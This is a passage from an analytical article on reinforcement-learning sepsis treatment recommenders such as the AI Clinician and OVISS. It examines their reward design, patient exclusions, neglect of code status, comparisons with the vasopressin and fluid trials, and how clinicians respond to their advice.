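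This man survived to day 90 in all five simulations. The researchers did not find that prediction credible, because fluids and vasopressors don't treat lung cancer. The policy recommended restrained doses for him, so an overoptimistic model doesn't always lead to heavier treatment.

The exclusion rule may also bias the comparison between drug and no drug, because it removes only patients who received the drug and died. If it removed 45 of the 135 deaths in the example's vasopressor group, mortality in that group would fall from 30% to 22% (90 of 405 patients), while mortality without the drug would stay at 41%. The apparent benefit of a useless drug would grow from 11 to 19 percentage points. This is an inference from the wording of the rule, not a measured effect.

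The inference is plausible because these patients were often dying despite high doses of vasopressors. Komorowski's team described them as severely ill people on high doses whose clinicians stopped treatment because it seemed futile. Removing them could make high doses look safer, while untreated patients who died just as quickly would still count. The rule therefore removes one push towards heavier treatment and may add another, and we can't tell from its wording which is stronger.

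The size of any bias depends on how many patients the rule removed. All the exclusions together removed 11.6% of eligible MIMIC-III admissions, or about 2,200. If a third of those were cases of withdrawn treatment, the rule would have removed more than 700 deaths, compared with about 3,200 deaths by day 90 remaining in the data.

Later studies vary in how they handle these patients. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), which uses a reward of +10 for survival and −10 for death, also excludes admissions with withdrawn treatment, as does *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) gives ±100 according to survival at 90 days, but lists exclusions only for age and missing data. *medR* doesn't list withdrawn treatment among its sepsis exclusions either, but it does exclude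 hospital stays shorter than 24 hours, which would remove some patients who chose comfort care and died quickly.

A sensitivity analysis could show how much the choice of which patients to exclude matters. Researchers would train one policy with the excluded patients put back and another without anyone who had an early treatment limitation, then count how many recommended doses differed. Komorowski's team described checks on other choices, such as the timing of laboratory results.

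### Whether the recommendations match what patients wanted

Hospital databases contain some of the information needed for such an analysis, because many hospitals record limits on treatment as a *code status*. *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* describes the four levels used at Stanford's hospital. Full code means no limits on resuscitation, and partial code rules out specific measures, such as a breathing tube. The other two are do-not-resuscitate and comfort care.

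reprodicu's *CODE STATUS*, the documentation of a project that maps intensive-care databases to common labels, lists similar entries in MIMIC-III and in eICU, which covers many American hospitals. The entries in MIMIC-IV carry dates and times. *Code Status Transitions of Patients with Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a study of patients with a type of brain hemorrhage, used them to trace when patients moved from full code to a limitation.

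Such limitations are common. Of 19,007 intensive-care patients at MIMIC's Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008, 6.5% had a do-not-resuscitate order on the first day and survived at least 48 hours. Others received an order later. These patients had all kinds of illness, and the share may be higher in sepsis. Among 77,329 patients hospitalized for sepsis in California in 2011, 27.5% had an order at some point during their stay. The AI Clinician paper's main table of patient characteristics doesn't include code status, so it doesn't show how many of its patients had a limitation.

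Patients are full code by default, so a record with no treatment limits is weak evidence of what a patient wants. The patient may want every treatment, or nobody may have asked. A study that relied on code status alone would probably underestimate how many patients would refuse the recommended care.

Code status is also not among the AI Clinician's 48 variables. A system built this way can therefore recommend a vasopressor for a patient who has refused it, though how often that would happen has to be measured. Three studies (Komorowski et al.; Ji et al.; Liu, Greenstein et al.) compared recommendations with clinicians' doses, which may or may not reflect patients' wishes. A simple first test would be to count how often a policy recommends a vasopressor for patients whose code status is "comfort measures only".

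Changing the reward wouldn't solve this problem by itself. A program rewarded for a lower SOFA score would also recommend drugs for a comfort-care patient if her code status were missing from the state. But a mortality-only reward affects how designers interpret a refusal. Nambiar and colleagues list patient preferences among the reasons clinicians may prescribe "suboptimal" treatment, alongside communication difficulties and limited experience. If only survival counts, a refusal that shortens life is suboptimal. A program designed to improve on such decisions will then treat the refusal as a mistake to correct, even though clinicians were right to respect it.

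### What a clinician can correct

The sepsis systems choose doses over a few days, not whether to resuscitate a patient, start a ventilator or end life support. Komorowski and colleagues describe their aim as decision support for clinicians, so a clinician who knows that a patient has chosen comfort care can ignore the recommended dose. This is a strong argument against the fear that such a system would force treatment on people who have clearly refused it.

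Mortality-only rewards may lead to more aggressive care than patients want, especially when their wishes are unclear or conditional. Vasopressors are a form of life support, and *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* groups them with ventilators and continuous dialysis. For example, a patient may agree to a time-limited trial of treatment. If the tool then recommends a slightly higher dose every four hours, a team that follows it may pass the point at which she wanted to stop, without ever making a separate decision to continue.

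A clinician at the bedside also cannot correct for refusals that distorted the training data. In the invented example, the tool recommends a useless drug for the 900 patients who want full treatment because 100 others refused it. The clinician would see no sign of the problem in any of the 900, since they all want to survive and the tool appears to serve that goal. They would get side effects and no benefit. Only the designers can fix this, by adding reliable information about treatment limitations to the state or by removing patients with limitations from the data, whether or not they received the drug. If they removed all 100 comfort-care patients, mortality would be 30% with or without the drug, and the tool would have no basis for recommending it.

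## Whether these recommendations have been shown to reduce deaths

No randomized trial appears to have compared deaths among patients treated with and without a system trained on a mortality-only reward. The evidence comes from old patient records, trials that compared similar treatments without AI, and experiments in which clinicians saw a system's advice about past patients.

### OVISS and its reward

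The most prominent recent result concerns vasopressin, which clinicians usually add when norepinephrine alone does not raise blood pressure enough. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine.

OVISS's reward combines death in hospital with changes in lactate, mean arterial pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose, so it is not a mortality-only system. In *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to appraising such studies, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) give two of the weights, −20 for a death and +1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, and warn that the small rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death.

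Discounting makes this more likely. OVISS uses a discount factor of 0.99, like the AI Clinician, but its steps last one hour instead of four, and a record can have 120 of them. If the penalty comes at the last step, a death at hour 120 subtracts only 20 × 0.99¹¹⁹ = 6 points from the value at the start. Six early reductions in norepinephrine would roughly offset that penalty. Vasopressin allows clinicians to use less norepinephrine, so this reward could favor vasopressin even if the drug did not reduce deaths.

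The team trained the program on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals, where between 28% and 43% of patients died, depending on the database. In the external data, the program would have used vasopressin much more often than clinicians did:

| | Clinicians | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
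| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose when it starts (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median SOFA score when it starts | 9 | 7 |

The 0.20 is a median, not a threshold. A quarter of the recommended starts came at doses of 0.08 or less, and a quarter at 0.45 or more. The two columns also cover different patients, because nearly three times as many people would get treatment under the rule.

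Kalimouttou and colleagues then compared hours when clinicians followed the rule with hours when they did not. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, following the rule was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The association was similar across the three outside databases, which is better external validation than most sepsis systems have had. But few patients received exactly what the rule recommended. Among the 2,362 for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it, only 14% started it in the recommended hour.

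The association also depends on choices that the designers could reasonably have made differently. It was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or weighted all parts of the reward equally. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11).

Confounding could also explain the association. The team calculated that a hidden variable could account for all of it if linked to both following the rule and survival by a factor of 1.46. The data did not include the source of the infection or when clinicians brought it under control, for instance by draining an abscess. Murray and colleagues note that antibiotics and bacterial culture results were also missing. Clinicians who gave good early care of this kind could plausibly also have given vasopressin early.

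As one check for bias, the team tested whether following the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered time blocks. It did not, which makes some errors in the analysis less likely. But this check would not detect confounding by severity, because being sicker does not make a patient more likely to die in an odd-numbered block than in an even-numbered one.

Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials before anyone uses the rule in patient care. The CHEST Physician headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, presents the association as causal. In the article, the intensive-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

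### What randomized trials of vasopressin found

Murray and colleagues point out that the benefit in OVISS is larger than randomized trials would suggest. Pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). The gap between this and the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 looks bigger than it is because the two measures differ. If 40% of patients die without the treatment, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to about 35% mortality and a relative risk of 0.95 to 38%. That is about five fewer deaths per 100 patients for OVISS and two for the trials, though the trial results are also consistent with no benefit. The conversion is rough because the OVISS ratio applies hour by hour.

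Most of these trials tested whether vasopressin helps, while OVISS is about when to start it. VASST, a trial of 778 patients, found no overall survival benefit from adding vasopressin to norepinephrine. But among patients who needed less than 15 µg of norepinephrine per minute, 26.5% of those given vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those given norepinephrine alone, according to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*. For a 75 kg patient, that limit is 0.20 µg/kg/min, which is also the OVISS median. This result is only weak support for OVISS, because the difference in effect between the milder and more severe groups could easily be due to chance (interaction P = 0.10).

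A later trial, VANISH, started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 µg/kg/min and found no significant difference in mortality. In May 2026, Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime reviewed these trials and OVISS in *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. They considered starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.2 µg/kg/min promising but still investigational.

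The VASSPR trial, reported in October 2026, directly compared earlier and later vasopressin. Under the trial's *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025), thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched every month between two strategies, with each hospital's first strategy chosen at random. Staff were to add vasopressin once the patient's other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine under one strategy and 0.4 under the other. Clinicians could depart from either strategy for an individual patient. The trial enrolled every adult who received vasopressors for septic shock and had no exclusion criteria, so it should include many patients with treatment limitations, whom other trials often leave out.

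Among 3,959 patients, 31.8% died within 28 days under the lower threshold for starting vasopressin and 33.0% under the higher one, according to HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026). A rough 95% interval for the effect of the lower threshold, assuming equal-sized groups and ignoring the clustering of patients within hospitals, runs from about 4 percentage points fewer deaths to nearly 2 points more. The trial gives no good evidence that starting earlier saves lives, but it can't rule out a modest benefit. In Europa Press's *Sepsis*, Peltan said that waiting to see whether a patient gets worse is safe and can avoid expensive infusions that the patient may not need.

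VASSPR is a fairly good test of the general advice from OVISS to start vasopressin earlier. The median highest dose of other vasopressors before vasopressin was 0.14 µg/kg/min under the lower threshold and 0.34 under the higher one, a difference slightly wider than the gap between the OVISS rule and clinicians. But the strategies changed treatment for only some patients. Even among those most likely to be affected, 68.0% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 42.7% under the higher one. If an earlier start lowered mortality by 5 percentage points but the trial changed treatment for only half of its patients, the difference between the groups would be 2.5 points, which VASSPR could easily have missed.

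VASSPR is a weaker test of the OVISS rule itself, because its trigger depended on the vasopressor dose alone, while the rule also uses the time since shock began, the SOFA score and lactate. The trial also adds little to the OVISS finding that following the rule was associated with roughly half the odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support. Both strategies had a median of 29 days without such support, but when most patients never need it, the median would stay the same even if the number who did need it changed.

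### Trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

Three large randomized trials have tested strategies that resemble the AI Clinician's general advice to give less fluid and use vasopressors more often. CLASSIC (2022) restricted fluid for intensive care patients with septic shock. CLOVERS (2023) and ARISE FLUIDS combined less fluid with earlier vasopressors in patients whose treatment began in the emergency department.

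| Trial | Patients | Deaths with less fluid | Deaths with more fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC | 1,554 | 42.3% | 42.1% |
| CLOVERS | 1,563 | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| ARISE FLUIDS | 1,000 | 16.4% | 14.4% |

All three trials counted deaths up to day 90, but CLOVERS left out deaths after patients had gone home. None found a clear difference in mortality. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.7 percentage points fewer deaths with less fluid to 4.9 points more in CLASSIC, and from 4.4 points fewer to 2.6 points more in CLOVERS. The trials were too small to detect the small reductions in mortality that Komorowski and colleagues considered worthwhile.

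These trials count against the idea that a general move from fluid to vasopressors would prevent half of all deaths, which is what the AI Clinician's estimated value would imply if taken literally. But none of them tested the AI Clinician's recommendations. According to St Emlyn's, in *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, Peake and colleagues enrolled patients in ARISE FLUIDS after their first one to two litres of fluid, and clinicians then followed the assigned strategy for 6 to 24 hours. The AI Clinician can recommend a different combination every four hours for up to three days, including more fluid for some patients and less for others.

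### Why an average result does not settle an individualized policy

A treatment can have no average effect and still be right for half of the patients. Suppose 1,000 patients belong to two equally large groups that respond in opposite ways:

| | Mortality with early vasopressors | Mortality with more fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30% | 40% |
| Group 2 | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone | 35% | 35% |

A trial that ignored the patient groups would show 35% mortality with either treatment. A policy that gave each group the correct treatment would lower mortality to 30%, so the trial result does not rule out that benefit.

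But the same result doesn't show that the policy works, only that it could. Mortality would also be 35% in both arms if the two treatments were equally good for everyone, and then no policy could improve on either. If patients did differ but the policy gave each group the wrong treatment, mortality would rise to 40%. Supporting an individualized policy therefore requires evidence that it correctly identifies which patients benefit from which treatment.

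A trial's average result is stronger evidence about a policy that recommends the same thing to nearly everyone than about one whose advice varies more from patient to patient, such as the AI Clinician. The OVISS rule would give vasopressin to 87% of patients. If following the rule lowered their mortality by 5 percentage points, giving vasopressin in the same way to the other 13% would have to raise theirs by about 33 points to bring the average effect to zero, which is hard to believe. A trial that gave the drug early to everyone in one group and found no average effect, with a narrow margin of error, would therefore be strong evidence against a large benefit from the rule. VASSPR is weaker evidence because many patients received similar treatment under both strategies.

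Researchers could run a fairer test with data from finished trials. For each VASSPR patient, they could work out whether the OVISS rule would have recommended starting early or waiting, and then compare the trial's two strategies within each group. If the rule is right, patients it would have started early should do better under the lower threshold, and the others should do better under the higher one. Because patients were randomly assigned to a strategy, hidden severity could not systematically favor either one, as it can in ordinary records. The analysis would still need many patients, especially in the small group for whom the rule recommends waiting.

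### What clinicians do with the advice

Even good recommendations can save lives only if they change treatment. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician with data from 18,143 MIMIC-IV patients and showed its recommendations to 24 intensive-care clinicians. Each clinician made decisions about four past patients, the first without advice. The researchers chose cases in which the system disagreed with what clinicians usually did. For both fluid and vasopressors, participants could only start or increase treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

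Clinicians chose the same combination as the system 42% of the time when they had seen its advice and 33% of the time when they had not. Explanations of the recommendation led clinicians to rate the system as more useful but not to agree with it more often. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, two always accepted at least part of it, and three either accepted each recommendation in full or rejected it. The remaining twelve did what the researchers call negotiating, such as accepting the fluid recommendation but not the vasopressor, changing the dose, or giving fluid first and waiting a few hours before deciding on the vasopressor.

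Clinicians resisted partly because of the system's design. The third of its five fluid levels was 75 ml over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Several were unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for four hours without checking its effect. Eleven wanted to examine the patient before deciding, for example with ultrasound or by raising her legs to see whether her circulation would respond to fluid.

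Estimates of lives saved rely on off-policy evaluation, which assumes that clinicians give every recommended dose. A clinician who accepts half of a recommendation follows a policy different from both the system's and that of the clinicians in the records, and nobody has estimated its value. If clinicians agreed fully 42% of the time, independently at each step, they would fully follow three recommendations in a row for only 7% of patients. Agreement would be higher in ordinary practice, because the study used cases chosen for disagreement.

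*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether advice improves decisions. Its system finds the 100 most similar situations in past patients' records and recommends the treatment after which the fewest patients died in hospital. The system chooses treatments solely by survival, though it does not use reinforcement learning. On old records from 6,928 patients, its policy scored significantly higher than the clinicians' treatment overall, but not in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

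The researchers then recruited 228 American critical care physicians and gave each four to six complex cases. They randomly assigned each physician to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand without seeing the system's output, and the researchers called the top-rated treatments optimal.

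| Advice shown | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice, although the single recommendation came close (P = 0.077). Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as the same fluid plan with a different vasopressor plan. A few wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. A system can therefore improve care a little even when its recommendations are worse than the physicians' own choices.

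The experiment also shows that a score from old records can be misleading. The system outscored clinicians on past patients overall, but in these cases it recommended the optimal treatment less often than physicians working alone chose it. The comparison is limited because experts decided which treatments were optimal, so a better treatment that they did not recognize would have counted against the system. Only patients' outcomes could show whether the system or the experts were right.

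### The missing trial

The 2026 experiment comes closest to a randomized test of a survival-trained recommender, but it used cases from old records and the advice could not affect any patient. A review by Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja, *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care*, describes reinforcement-learning studies in intensive care as largely retrospective and calls for prospective trials. It cites one system for controlling blood sugar after heart surgery whose recommendations were at least as safe and acceptable as those of experienced clinicians in tests with human evaluators. Most systems have not reached this stage of testing, but the results do not show whether the system reduces deaths.

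According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the OVISS team planned to use its model in real clinical settings before offering it nationally. Use alone would not show whether the model saves lives, because hospitals that adopt it may differ from others or improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time. A trial could avoid this problem by copying the design of VASSPR, with hospitals switching the tool on and off each month in random order. It would test the advice as clinicians use it, including the parts they change or ignore.

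Such a trial would have to be large. Peltan and colleagues planned VASSPR for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. Detecting a fall from 33% to 31% would take about 17,000 patients, even without allowing for differences between hospitals. If clinicians followed only half of the recommendations, that fall of 2 percentage points might require recommendations that would lower mortality by 4 points if fully followed.
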